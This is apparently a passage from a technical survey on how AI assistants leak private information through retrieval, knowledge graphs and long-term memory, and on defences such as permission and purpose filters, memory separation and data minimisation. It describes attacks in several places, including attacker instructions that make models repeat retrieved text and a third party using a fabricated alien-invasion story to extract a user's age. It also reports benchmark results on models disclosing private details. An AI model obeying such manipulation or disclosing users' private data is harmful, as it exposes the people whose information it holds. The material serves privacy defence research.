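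Thornton tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents from four tenants. When only the ordinary search was filtered, 95.4% of 350 ordinary questions brought at least one forbidden item into the context, and the average was 16 forbidden items out of 110. Without the graph, the same questions brought in none. With the graph, the rate was 69.5% on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, divided by department, and 8.5% on annual reports from 20 companies, divided by industry. None of these leaks required an attack. In about half the leaking questions on the synthetic documents, the link was something incidental, such as a date or a sum of money, rather than one of the shared names Thornton had planted.

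Rechecking permissions on every item that the links led to reduced the rate to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. The check ran after the links had been followed but before the model read anything, so a late filter can work. The check also removed some useful material, because the entries for names belong to no tenant and so all failed it. The average number of permitted items fell from 94 to 56, which was still far more than the ten that the ordinary search found alone. Thornton suggests recording which tenants mention each name, which would keep more of the entries, but hasn't tested this.

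In the March 2026 version of this paper, no forbidden item got through when Thornton randomly changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, or when an attacker forged up to 10%. Liu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of the opposite, that such defences remain vulnerable when 5–10% of labels are randomly wrong.

This result doesn't show that the check is safe against bad labels in general, because the random test didn't change the tenant labels, which the check relies on most. The result is surprising even for sensitivity labels, because a confidential engineering document relabelled as public should pass the check for any engineer. One possible explanation is that the test used the altered labels to decide what counted as a leak. Thornton also warns that an attacker who can choose a document's labels when adding it can get around the check.

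### Why not tell the model to keep a secret?

A simpler approach is to retrieve everything and instruct the model not to reveal certain documents. This lets the model use a fact without disclosing it. For example, it could avoid scheduling a meeting during Dana's appointments without mentioning them. But the documents are then in the context, so keeping them secret depends on the model obeying the company rather than the user.

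Better models don't necessarily leak less. *LeakDojo*, a framework for measuring leaks from RAG systems, tested six known attacks on 14 language models and four datasets. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more of the retrieved text, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. The total leakage was close to the product of two factors: how well the attacker's queries brought text into the context, and how well the attacker's instructions got the model to repeat it. For a forbidden document, a working filter makes the first factor zero, so the product is zero however well the attacker's instructions work.

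Liu and colleagues tested related protections on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. An instruction to summarise the sources in the model's own words barely changed how many exact facts appeared in the output. The rate fell by 0.4 percentage points with one model and did not change with another, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The instruction was meant to prevent copying, so one that named the secret facts might have worked better.

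A program that deleted any run of eight words matching a protected source completely stopped the model from copying passages of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). However, an attacker who could adapt to the replies still recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after the first question and 48.3% by the third. When documents were filtered before retrieval, the model again copied passages in 9.4–12.5% of cases if 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system let unlabelled documents through.

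### Filters reproduce the permissions a company already has

A permission filter can work correctly and still show people information they were never meant to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a sketch from December 2026 in which an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot to help write her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February.

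Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem seems common.

According to the Microsoft documentation that John cites, Copilot shows users only company data that they already have permission to view. This restriction would not have helped if someone had saved the restructuring plan on a site open to the whole company. John also lists public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a plan for cleaning up permissions. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software company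 CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data.

These permissions did less harm when people had to search for files themselves. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough inconvenience would deter curious employees, but an agent doesn't get tired or frustrated. The argument applies to inference too. Dana's manager could have compared her leave with her taxi claims and looked up the address, but few managers would have spent an afternoon on it, whereas an assistant can do it in seconds without anyone intending to pry.

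Bargury therefore doubts that filtering is enough. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* (2026), Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting misuse and reacting quickly. Monitoring can reveal a badly shared folder before many people find it, but Brenda would still know the date. Monitoring seems better as an addition to a filter than as a replacement.

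In the Copilot bug of early 2026, the permission filter worked, but a further rule failed to keep Copilot from using emails labelled confidential that the user could read. Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, since the emails were the users' own. Cleaning up permissions would not have prevented this, so a company that wants to limit use as well as access has to test both.

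### Purpose filters and the clinic example

Dana's manager is allowed to read all three sources, so they all pass a permission filter, however accurate the labels are and wherever the check runs. A knowledge graph would make the problem worse because the taxi claims and the directory entry share an address. A single search that found the claims could follow that link to the clinic, and checking permissions at each step would not prevent this.

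A purpose filter can limit the assistant's search to the records its task requires. Scheduling requires the leave records, so the assistant in the scheduling program can search only those. It can tell the manager that Dana is off every Tuesday afternoon, which the manager needs to know to move the meeting, but it can't look up any addresses.

The protection is weaker in the expenses program. Approving a taxi claim may well involve checking where the taxi went, so the program has good reason to read both the expense records and the directory, which together are enough to find the clinic. The company could let the program check only whether an address is an approved business destination, but a filter on whole documents can't limit what a record reveals in this way.

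Purposes also have to be narrow. If the company describes the assistant's purpose as "answering staff questions", every domain is needed and the filter removes nothing. The purpose must also be hard for the user to change. Otherwise, a manager asking about a meeting can pick "expense approval" from a menu and get the same answer with little extra effort. An agent that can change its own purpose halfway through a task creates the same problem, so the software should fix the purpose at the start and apply it to every search.

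The experiments described here measure whether people receive documents they have no right to, and none tests a purpose filter. Access rights are easier to score because each document has a right answer. Liu and colleagues found that only 16 of the 118 papers in their survey treated an authorised user as the threat. The case for purpose filters therefore rests on reasoning about examples like Dana's, and it is unclear how often real tasks would need the same combination that the filter should prevent.

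The two filters protect against different people:

| Who might learn the secret | Permission filter | Purpose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no right to a document | Stops them if the permissions and labels are right | Not enough alone, because someone without the right may have a suitable task |
| A user entitled to every document, such as Dana's manager | No protection | Works if the task doesn't need the revealing combination |
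| The recipient of something the assistant writes | Works if it uses the recipient's permissions | Works if the task doesn't need the revealing documents |
| An outsider who sees an agent's web searches | No protection if it uses the employee's permissions | Works only if the task doesn't need private files |

The employee whose expense report exposed a lunch with a competitor's recruiter was allowed to see the calendar, the contact card and the search history. A filter set to the manager's permissions would have excluded any of these the manager couldn't open. A purpose filter would have excluded at least the search history, because a lunch claim doesn't require it. In the case of the outsider in *MosaicLeaks*, the tasks required both private files and the web, so neither filter could have removed the private files without making the tasks impossible.

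Both filters also treat each query separately, so a manager can still spread the questions over several days or programs. Few studies of defences address this kind of accumulation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified the attacks in 31 of 64 attack papers as aiming at effects spread over many queries or records, such as recovering an unknown collection piece by piece. Only 2 of 56 defence papers addressed attacks of that kind.

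## Separating an assistant's long-term memories by domain

The documents a company's filters screen usually have an owner and a folder. Many assistants also store facts about the user from past conversations. These facts have no folder, and the simplest systems don't separate them by domain.

### How memories reach later conversations

During or just after a conversation, a language model saves short sentences stating facts that may be useful later, such as "the user is vegetarian". When the user starts another conversation, the software adds saved sentences to the model's context.

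The simplest method is to add all of them. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the resulting prompt as

$$p = [\,M_u \parallel q\,]$$

where $M_u$ is the list of memories about user *u*, *q* is the question, and the bars mean that one text follows the other. They report that system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually work in roughly this way. Since nothing searches the list, there is no search for a filter to restrict. If Dana has told her assistant about her treatment, her overdue rent and a difficult client, all three are in the context when she asks for an email to that client. The model has to work out for itself which ones to ignore.

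Some assistants now sort their long-term memories by subject. In 2026, ChatGPT replaced its list of single facts with a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Claude saves its memories by topic, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Sorting makes memories easier for the user to check and correct, but it doesn't by itself limit what the model reads.

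### How often memories leak into unrelated answers

PersistBench tests how well models handle a flat list of memories. It has 500 samples, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories of an invented user. In 200 samples, some of the memories come from domains unrelated to the question, and the model fails if they influence its answer inappropriately. Another 200 test whether memories of the user's beliefs make the model agree with the user when it should be objective. The last 100 are controls in which a good answer needs at least one of the memories, so they identify models that avoid leaks by ignoring every memory.

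The samples are deliberately hard. A language model wrote candidates, and a search algorithm kept varying the ones that most reliably made three test models fail. Pulipaka and colleagues then tried the best candidates on other models, and people checked every sample for realism. Another language model graded the answers, and a model failed a sample if it clearly leaked information in any of its three attempts. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often an assistant leaks information in everyday use.

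Across 18 models, the median failure rate on the leakage samples was 53%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did worst, at 91%. On the control set, failure rates ranged from 2% to 59%, with a median of 16.5%.

The control set matters because a model can leak little simply by making little use of its memories. GPT-4o may have done this, since it failed only 13% of the leakage samples but didn't make full use of helpful memories in 53% of the control samples. Claude Opus 4.5 failed slightly more of the leakage samples, at 18%, but only 2% of the control samples. A model can evidently learn to tell useful memories from irrelevant ones, and newer models may be better at it than these.

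The leaks depended partly on which memories accompanied which question. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories between samples, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Many leaks came from questions that connected two domains through a broad idea. Memories about education paired with questions about health had the highest failure rate, 61%. This is a problem for filters based on relevance, because a memory that leaks often resembles the question in some way, just as a useful one does.

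### Withholding memories or only sorting them

Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model fewer memories, either by applying a similarity threshold or by using a separate language model to select which memories to pass on.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory and changed only the layout. They ran seven models on PersistBench with three kinds of headings, which a language model assigned:

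- The fixed version uses eleven domains, including health, employment, finance and housing.
- The dynamic version starts with those domains but lets the model add others, such as "family", where they fit better.
- The tree version divides each domain into subcategories, so that health might contain "conditions" and "medications".

They also tested a similarity threshold for comparison.

| Change to the memories | Leakage failures | Failures to use helpful memories |
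|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 0 to 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| A model selects memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
| Threshold of 0.5 (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% |
| Fixed headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → about 50.5% | 23.3% → 24.4% |
| Dynamic headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → about 47.4% | 23.3% → 20.7% |

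The threshold of 0.6 stopped the leaks but also removed almost everything useful. Similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether a memory matters. For example, "Dana is allergic to nuts" has little in common with "Where should I take the team for lunch?". A model that selects memories can make that connection, which probably explains why it reduced leakage while losing far fewer useful memories. However, most of the leaks remained.

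Hannoon and colleagues report average reductions in leakage of 5.7% for fixed headings, 8.8% for dynamic headings and 4.2% for the tree. These figures must be percentage points. With dynamic headings, the four largest drops were between 10 and 14 points, which are relative reductions of 17% to 20% (DeepSeek V3.2, for example, went from 69.0% to 55.0%). Since leakage fell in all seven models, the average relative reduction would be above 10%, higher than the reported 8.8%.

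An improvement of 8.8 points is useful for a change that takes so little effort, and the model also used helpful memories slightly better. But the model still reads the same facts, so it can combine an address under one heading with an appointment under another. Headings also worked less well for memories that belong to several domains, and for memories filed under one domain but closely connected to another.

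Neither study reports a test of real separation by domain, in which the system loads only the sections that a question needs. This would keep most irrelevant memories out of the context, but it would also leave out Dana's allergy when the question is about lunch, unless the system loaded health memories for restaurant questions.

Another option is to instruct the model on which memories to use. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced leakage but also suppressed helpful memories. An automatically optimised prompt better balanced preventing leakage with using helpful memories by asking the model to distinguish between directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones. Like the headings, the prompt left all the memories in the context.

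### Leaks within the right domain

Even a system that picks the right domain can share too much information from it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details in domains such as finance, health, housing and relationships. The model gets all of a person's details and must write a message for a particular purpose and recipient, such as a loan application to a bank. Each person has about 46 such tasks. An average task requires about 7 of the details, while about 84 would be inappropriate to share.

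Mireshghallah and colleagues based these judgements on contextual integrity. GPT-5 made each judgement ten times in the role of each of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and only unanimous verdicts counted. This leaves out debatable cases, but the standard is still a language model's view of what people would find inappropriate.

The violation rate is the share of details that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that it included. With five answers per task, GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, at 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, at 44%. Qwen-3 32B had the highest violation rate, at 69.1%, with a completeness of 57.6%. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25.1% and a completeness of 56.6%.

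Violations accumulate as people use the assistant for more tasks. With one answer per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Some increase is built into the measure, because a detail that has leaked once stays in the count. That seems fair, since the user can't take the information back. Asking for several answers has a similar effect. A 2% risk per answer becomes almost 10% over five answers.

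Separating domains would prevent only some of these leaks. One answer, a message to a landlord about a lease, mentioned a suspended nursing licence, and another told a financial aid office about a change in blood pressure medication. A model with access only to housing or financial memories could not have made those mistakes. But when GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it revealed 81.7% of the financial details the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't. Restricting the model to financial memories would not prevent the second kind of disclosure, because the unneeded details are also financial.

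The experiments support withholding memories where possible. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added inappropriate details and kept the number of necessary ones constant, GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same. Stricter instructions reduced violations, but only by making the model leave out necessary details too.

Training may work better than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from two versions of itself, one given explanations of why certain details should be shared and the other given explanations of why the rest should not. The trained models got better at sharing only what a task needs, and the gains extended to tests with accumulated private memories. Like instructions, however, this method relies on the model to withhold information and does not limit what it can read.

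### Combining clues from several conversations

PersistBench and CIMemories test what models do with facts already stated in memory. In CIMemories, Mireshghallah and colleagues count a detail as revealed only if the message states its full value, so a strong hint doesn't count. These tests, like most of the evidence on separated memories, are therefore only indirect evidence about inference.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests inference directly with a benchmark called MemJoin. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, the user comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. An assistant that remembers all three can mention the counselling when the user only wants a packing list for the appointment. This is much like the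 earlier clinic example, except that the clues are in the assistant's memories instead of company records.

MemJoin has 288 synthetic cases, each with a sensitive fact that follows from the user's whole conversation history but not from any single conversation. Yang and colleagues used three language models to check this. Six memory systems then saved the conversations one at a time, and each retrieved up to five memories for a later task that didn't require the sensitive fact. The model that wrote the answers, Qwen3.5-9B, had instructions not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers connected the user with the right service, place and date.

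The model disclosed the fact in 22.9% of cases with the full conversations in its context, in 5.9–13.9% with the memory systems, and in none without any history. These rates exclude partial disclosures. An answer that revealed the user's counselling but not the date would not count, though it might do just as much harm.

The memory systems did better partly because they lost information. In LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, the service, place and date all reached the model in only 60.2% of attempts. The links between memories also mattered. When names and identifiers appeared in several memories, Yang and colleagues replaced them with a different label in each, which made it harder for the model to tell that the memories concerned the same person. In 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0%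 to 1.9% with MemGPT.

They also compared five defences. The results for A-Mem were:

| Defence | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Stricter privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Mask or generalise personal details | 0% | 5.2% |
| Replace shared names and identifiers | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieve only one memory | 0% | 13.2% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% |

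Retrieving a single memory protects the secret almost by design, since no single conversation contains it. It also removes most of the benefit of memory, judged against the 12.8% of tasks the model completed with no history. The answer filter's apparent improvement in task performance comes mostly from tasks that require the answer to leave out unrelated personal information. It brought no such gain on tasks judged by their content. Even without a defence, the model completed only about a fifth of the tasks, so these figures are a weak guide to what a more capable assistant would lose.

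None of the five defences separates memories by domain. Separation should help when the clues lie in different domains and the task needs only one of them. For example, a packing list might need the date from the user's schedule but not the booking code. But the separation has to start when the system saves the memories, because it can merge facts from several conversations into one entry that may already contain the conclusion. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, it had not done so when it read the original conversations, so reorganising memories can evidently make some secrets easier to reveal.

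### Separating memories by audience

Another way to divide memories is by who was present when the assistant learned them. Sibo Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes this for a personal agent that talks to its owner in private and also takes part in conversations with other people. Each memory *F* has an audience, $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$. In a conversation *C* with viewers $V(C)$, the system may put the memory into the context only if

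$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

which means that everyone now present must belong to the memory's audience.

Suppose Dana's agent learns one fact in a chat with Dana and Bob, and another in a group that also includes Alice. When Dana and Bob talk without Alice, the agent may use both facts. In the group it may use only the second, because Alice wasn't there for the first. When Dana is alone with the agent, it may use all its memories. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories. An attacker who plants a false memory can't widen its audience, because the system sets the audience from the list of participants, not from the memory's content.

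Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios. No forbidden memory entered the context, every permitted one was available, and the system fell back to public memories in all 16 cases where it should have. Liu acknowledges that the absence of forbidden memories follows from the design, because the software compares two lists of people without relying on the model's judgement. The test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly if the messaging system identifies the participants correctly.

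The rule checks memories one at a time, but it also limits what the model can infer from them together. Two memories enter the context only if everyone present belongs to the audience of both. Each person could therefore, in principle, have worked out whatever the model infers from them, using the same conversations and public information. Domain labels don't guarantee this. The protection is incomplete, because Bob may have heard the clues months apart and never connected them until the agent did.

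Summaries are harder to handle because they can combine facts from several audiences. Liu's system can't check the parts of a combined summary separately, so it shows the summary only to the owner. The system also blocks some harmless answers. For example, if Bob and Alice each learn about Dana's holiday in separate chats, the agent can't mention it when they are together. Liu accepts this because working out what people already know would require the system to interpret the content of memories, which could cause new leaks.

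When Dana privately asks the agent to write to her team, the system would have to count the recipients as viewers. Otherwise, the agent could use any of her memories in the draft. Liu makes no claims about the safety of an agent's actions.

### Project memories in Claude

Claude users can set the boundaries between memories themselves by creating projects. When Anthropic introduced memory for business customers in 2025, it gave each project a separate memory, so a consultant can keep one project for each client. According to Anthropic's help page on memory, a project's memory is also separate from chats outside projects, and a search of past conversations inside a project covers only that project.

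Another Anthropic help page describes a weaker boundary, perhaps because it covers a different version of the feature. According to this page, Claude uses both the project's memory and the user's memory from ordinary chats when working in a project. It can also refer to the project's memory outside the project unless the user changes a setting, but it cannot use one project's memory in another. Under these rules, an ordinary chat could draw on two clients' projects, although neither project could draw on the other.

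In August 2026, Anthropic removed a different barrier, the one between Claude's chat and Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reported that the two now share memories when Cowork runs in the cloud. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and the shared memory already includes who the manager is and how they like updates written. Users don't have to repeat themselves, but something Dana mentions in a chat can also influence a document that Cowork prepares for someone else.

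By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow these, but Claude never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. These rules stop Claude from saving a diagnosis directly, but they are less suited to preventing inference, because Claude does save "the people and places in your work and life". Dana's free Tuesday afternoons and the address she travels to could look like ordinary practical details. Yang and colleagues point out that a memory may be harmless when the system saves it and become revealing only when later records are added.

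### A one-way boundary around health

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to a small group of users in January 2026, it put a one-way boundary around health information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space with its own conversations, files and memories. Health chats could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent move or a change in lifestyle, but ordinary chats could not use anything from the health space. With *G* for the general information and *H* for the health information, the model could draw on

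$$\text{ordinary chat: } G \qquad\qquad \text{health chat: } G \cup H$$

This design keeps a test result from appearing in an email to a client, as long as the result is stored only in the health space. It also keeps the health chats useful, because the assistant can consider a user's recent house move when it discusses their poor sleep.

However, the protected space is also where the model can combine the most information. It could compare Dana's test results with her working hours and what she has said about her drinking, and draw a conclusion that neither her medical records nor her ordinary chats contain. She may want that help, and it reveals nothing to others if only she reads it. But the conclusion can leave the space in other ways. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, users could share their health conversations, and an outside app they had enabled could receive relevant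 parts of a conversation. A one-way boundary doesn't control this sharing, so it needs separate checks.

The boundary also doesn't prevent inferences about health from general information. If Dana has mentioned her Tuesdays and the clinic's address in ordinary chats, both are in *G*, and the model can combine them without access to *H*. Anything she says directly about her health outside the health space is also in *G*. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), people with access to Health had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it. ChatGPT would suggest moving these conversations into Health, but evidently people often didn't move them.

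OpenAI responded in July 2026 by removing the boundary in the new version of the service. ChatGPT can now use connected medical records and Apple Health data in any conversation, if the user permits it. OpenAI argues that switching to a separate space was an unnecessary step, since people often need health information for other tasks, such as finding a recipe that suits a food allergy.

At the launch in July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before each use of this data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which by default allows "low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the connected records, but it can create general memories from conversations that use health data. What Dana tells ChatGPT about a test result could therefore come up in a later chat about something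 else.

OpenAI has added a check before ChatGPT does anything in another connected service that could disclose health information, such as sending a training plan to a running partner. The check compares the disclosure with what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. This addresses one of the ways health information could leave despite the original boundary, but the check applies when information is about to be shared, so it doesn't limit what the model combines beforehand.

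People who used the original version still have their old health chats in a project whose memories aren't used outside it. OpenAI suggests that anyone else who wants that separation create a project for health conversations and turn on project-only memory.

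## Cutting the context down to what the task needs

A system that searches only the right domain can still give the model too much information, as when GPT-5 disclosed more about a user's finances to a financial aid office than the office needed. The system can also cut down the retrieved material before the main model reads it, by dropping some passages, passing on single fields instead of whole records, or replacing exact details with vaguer ones.

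### Fewer passages or shorter ones

The simplest way to shorten the context is to lower *k*, the number of passages a search returns. A similarity threshold also shortens the list, but it made the memory systems lose most of their useful memories. A low *k* works if the clues are spread over more passages than the model receives, as they were in MemJoin when the system retrieved a single memory.

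A limit of three or four passages would protect Dana much less. Her leave record, one taxi claim and the directory entry are only three passages, and if twelve claims give the same address, it hardly matters which one the search returns. An agent can also search again, so a limit on each search doesn't limit the total. The number of passages seems to matter little for some other attacks too. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who try to find out whether a particular document is in the store. With the paper's defence in place, they succeeded only slightly more often as *k*, the number of passages retrieved, rose from 1 to 10.

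A language model can also condense the passages to fit the question. This removes unrelated details but keeps whatever the question is about. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), summaries reduced leaks when the attacker would take anything in the store. They did not help when the attacker wanted one specific item, and could make that item more prominent. Dana's manager is asking about one specific person, so a good summary would probably put her Tuesdays and the address side by side.

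*Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) reports that replacing passages with a few extracted facts reveals less of the stored text than summarising them. The remaining facts can still allow cross-domain inference, since three short ones are enough to expose Dana.

### The taxi claims, field by field

It is more useful to choose which details to remove. Suppose Dana takes one taxi every Tuesday for $18, and each claim records the date, the fare and the address. Her manager is using the assistant in the expenses program, which can read the claims and the directory. The company could give the model less and less of each claim:

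| What the model gets | What it can still work out about Dana | Expense questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date, fare and address | She goes to a cancer clinic every Tuesday | All of them |
| Date and fare | She takes a taxi every Tuesday to somewhere about $18 away | Totals, duplicate claims, fares over a limit |
| Date, fare and district | The same, plus the part of town, which may point to the clinic | The same, plus whether the fare suits the distance |
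| Monthly total | Very little | Spending against the budget |

With the address removed, the assistant can no longer use the directory to check whether Dana went to a business address. The manager, who knows that she is off on Tuesday afternoons, can still conclude that she has a regular appointment somewhere, but it could be a class or a meeting with a client.

How much a district hides depends on what is in it. If the directory lists 40 places there, a blind guess has a 1 in 40 chance of being right. If only four of them are places where someone would spend an afternoon every week, the chance rises to 1 in 4. If the district consists mainly of a hospital, the inference is almost as easy as it was with the full address. Replacing the address with its type, "medical facility", would be worse still, because that hides the street but directly reveals what the model would otherwise have to infer.

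The monthly total removes the dates as well as the destinations. Even then, totals of $72 in months with four Tuesdays and $90 in months with five would fit a weekly Tuesday ride, although they don't show where it goes. The total also has a serious drawback, because nobody can approve or reject a claim from it.

For approvals, a program can check the address against the list of approved business destinations and give the model only "yes" or "no". This answer reveals little as long as the list is long and varied. This approach is often better than making a field vaguer, but someone has to know in advance which question the program will need to answer.

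### One model to choose and another to talk

An administrator can write such rules by hand for an expenses program, where the records have fixed fields and the tasks are few, but a personal assistant gets requests that nobody has planned for. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) proposed letting a language model choose what information each task needs, and keeping that model away from outsiders. The name comes from the computer security term for a physical separation between two networks.

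Limiting the context is meant to protect users whose assistant deals with a third party, such as a restaurant, on their behalf. If the assistant has all the user's data in its context, the third party can persuade it to share too much. In one example, the restaurant tells the assistant that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless it reveals the user's age. The assistant treats the story as true and decides that sharing the age is appropriate.

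AirGapAgent splits the work in two. Before the conversation starts, a minimiser *M* reads the task *t* and all the user's data *U*, and selects what the task needs. A second model *A* then answers the third party's question *q* using only that selection:

$$U_{\min} = M(t, U), \qquad \text{answer} = A(q, t, U_{\min})$$

Because *q* never reaches the minimiser, the third party can't influence which data it selects. The third party may still convince the second model of a false story, such as an alien landing, but that model can't reveal the user's age because it never received it. If the third party has a good reason to ask for something else, the system can pass the request to the user for approval.

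Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on 20 invented people, each with 26 personal details, and on tasks such as booking a table or preparing for a doctor's appointment. These are the results for Gemini Ultra on an easier part of the test, with 20 of the details and six of the eight tasks:

| Agent | Appropriate details shared | Private details withheld | Private details withheld under manipulation |
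|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |

The split almost completely removed the effect of the manipulation but lowered utility by about ten percentage points. With GPT-4, it lowered utility by less than one point on ordinary questions, but protection under manipulation was weaker, at 86.8%. Gemini Ultra also wrote the labels for what was appropriate, which may have inflated its own results.

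The minimiser needs the exact task as input. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the domain, such as healthcare or recommendations, the share of private details it withheld fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. For suggesting a film, the share fell from 94.3% to 34.8%. A domain label may therefore be good enough for choosing where to search but too broad for deciding what to pass on.

The test asks about one detail at a time, so it measures direct disclosure, but its gender results include a small example of inference. The minimiser withheld the user's gender in 73% of the manipulated cases where it should have, but when the questions were open-ended, the second model declined to state it in only 39%. Wrong guesses count as failures, so the second model was not necessarily right in the other 61%. But an email address often contains a first name, which can suggest gender, and a minimiser that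 lets the address through also reveals that name.

### How little the main model needs

AirGapAgent asks a model what seems necessary. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, instead measured what is necessary by removing details and checking whether the answer got worse. They define the best version of a prompt as the one that reveals least while utility stays above a fixed level γ:

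$$\max_{a}\ \mathrm{Priv}(\tau(x; a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Util}(\tau(x; a)) \ge \gamma$$

Here *x* is the user's message, and *a* specifies whether to delete each personal detail, replace it with something vaguer, or keep it. The function τ carries out those actions. A search starts from the most heavily censored version and restores details one step at a time until the answer passes. A program then replaces any placeholders in the answer with the original details.

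GPT-5 could do without most of the personal details in 315 real chat messages. A search by Zhou and colleagues deleted 85.7% of the details and made 8.6% vaguer, leaving only 5.7% in full. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% in full. The researchers then used two other models to try to recover the hidden details from the remaining text. Depending on the dataset, these models recovered 2.7–7.7% of the deleted details and 5.6–14.9% of the vaguer ones, so deleting was safer wherever the task allowed it.

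The search measures what the answering model needs, but it wouldn't work as a defence against that model, because it sends the model versions of the message with nearly everything still in place. A practical system has to predict which details the model needs without testing them on it, and the models Zhou and colleagues tested were bad at this. They mostly shared more than necessary, often because they made a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

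Training a model for this one job helps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, did so for agents that operate a computer. Such an agent often receives an outline of everything on the screen, including notifications and other windows that have nothing to do with its task. Before the outline leaves the user's device, a small local model gives each element *e* two scores from 0 to 10, for how sensitive it is (*s*) and how necessary it is for the task (*n*). A fixed rule then decides what happens to it:

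$$\text{action}(e) = \begin{cases} \text{remove} & \text{if } n < 1 \\ \text{replace with a placeholder} & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and } s \ge 5 \\ \text{keep} & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and } s < 5 \end{cases}$$

For example, if the task is to reply to an email, a login code in a notification should be removed and the text of the email should stay. In 662 test cases based on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, Minim leaked 10.1% as much unneeded sensitive information as sending the whole screen would. It kept 94.9% of the elements critical to the task and 99.3% of the critical buttons and input fields. General language models given the same scoring instructions kept about as much of the critical content but leaked 19.4–31.2% as much sensitive information as the whole screen, with the largest model, at 70 billion parameters, leaking the most.

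Yu and colleagues use the surviving elements as a proxy for task success, but an agent might still fail when the right button is there. Their leakage score covers only elements that the task doesn't need, while Minim uses placeholders for elements it classifies as necessary. When they switched placeholders off and showed those elements in full, the score rose only from 10.10% to 10.14%. The experiment therefore can't establish how much information a placeholder protects.

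Some tasks need an exact detail only at the end. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this in an assistant that runs partly on the user's device and partly in the cloud. To find a dentist, the device sends the cloud model a neighbourhood instead of an address and a week instead of a date. The cloud model returns several dentists, and the device chooses among them using the exact address and calendar, which never leave it. In 100 medical booking tasks, this lowered an attacker's re-identification rate from 64.3% to 23.1%. With two of the three cloud models, task success stayed close to that of the unprotected system. *ToolMinimize* (2026) applies a similar idea to the details an agent puts into each tool request.

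### Written rules for what to hide

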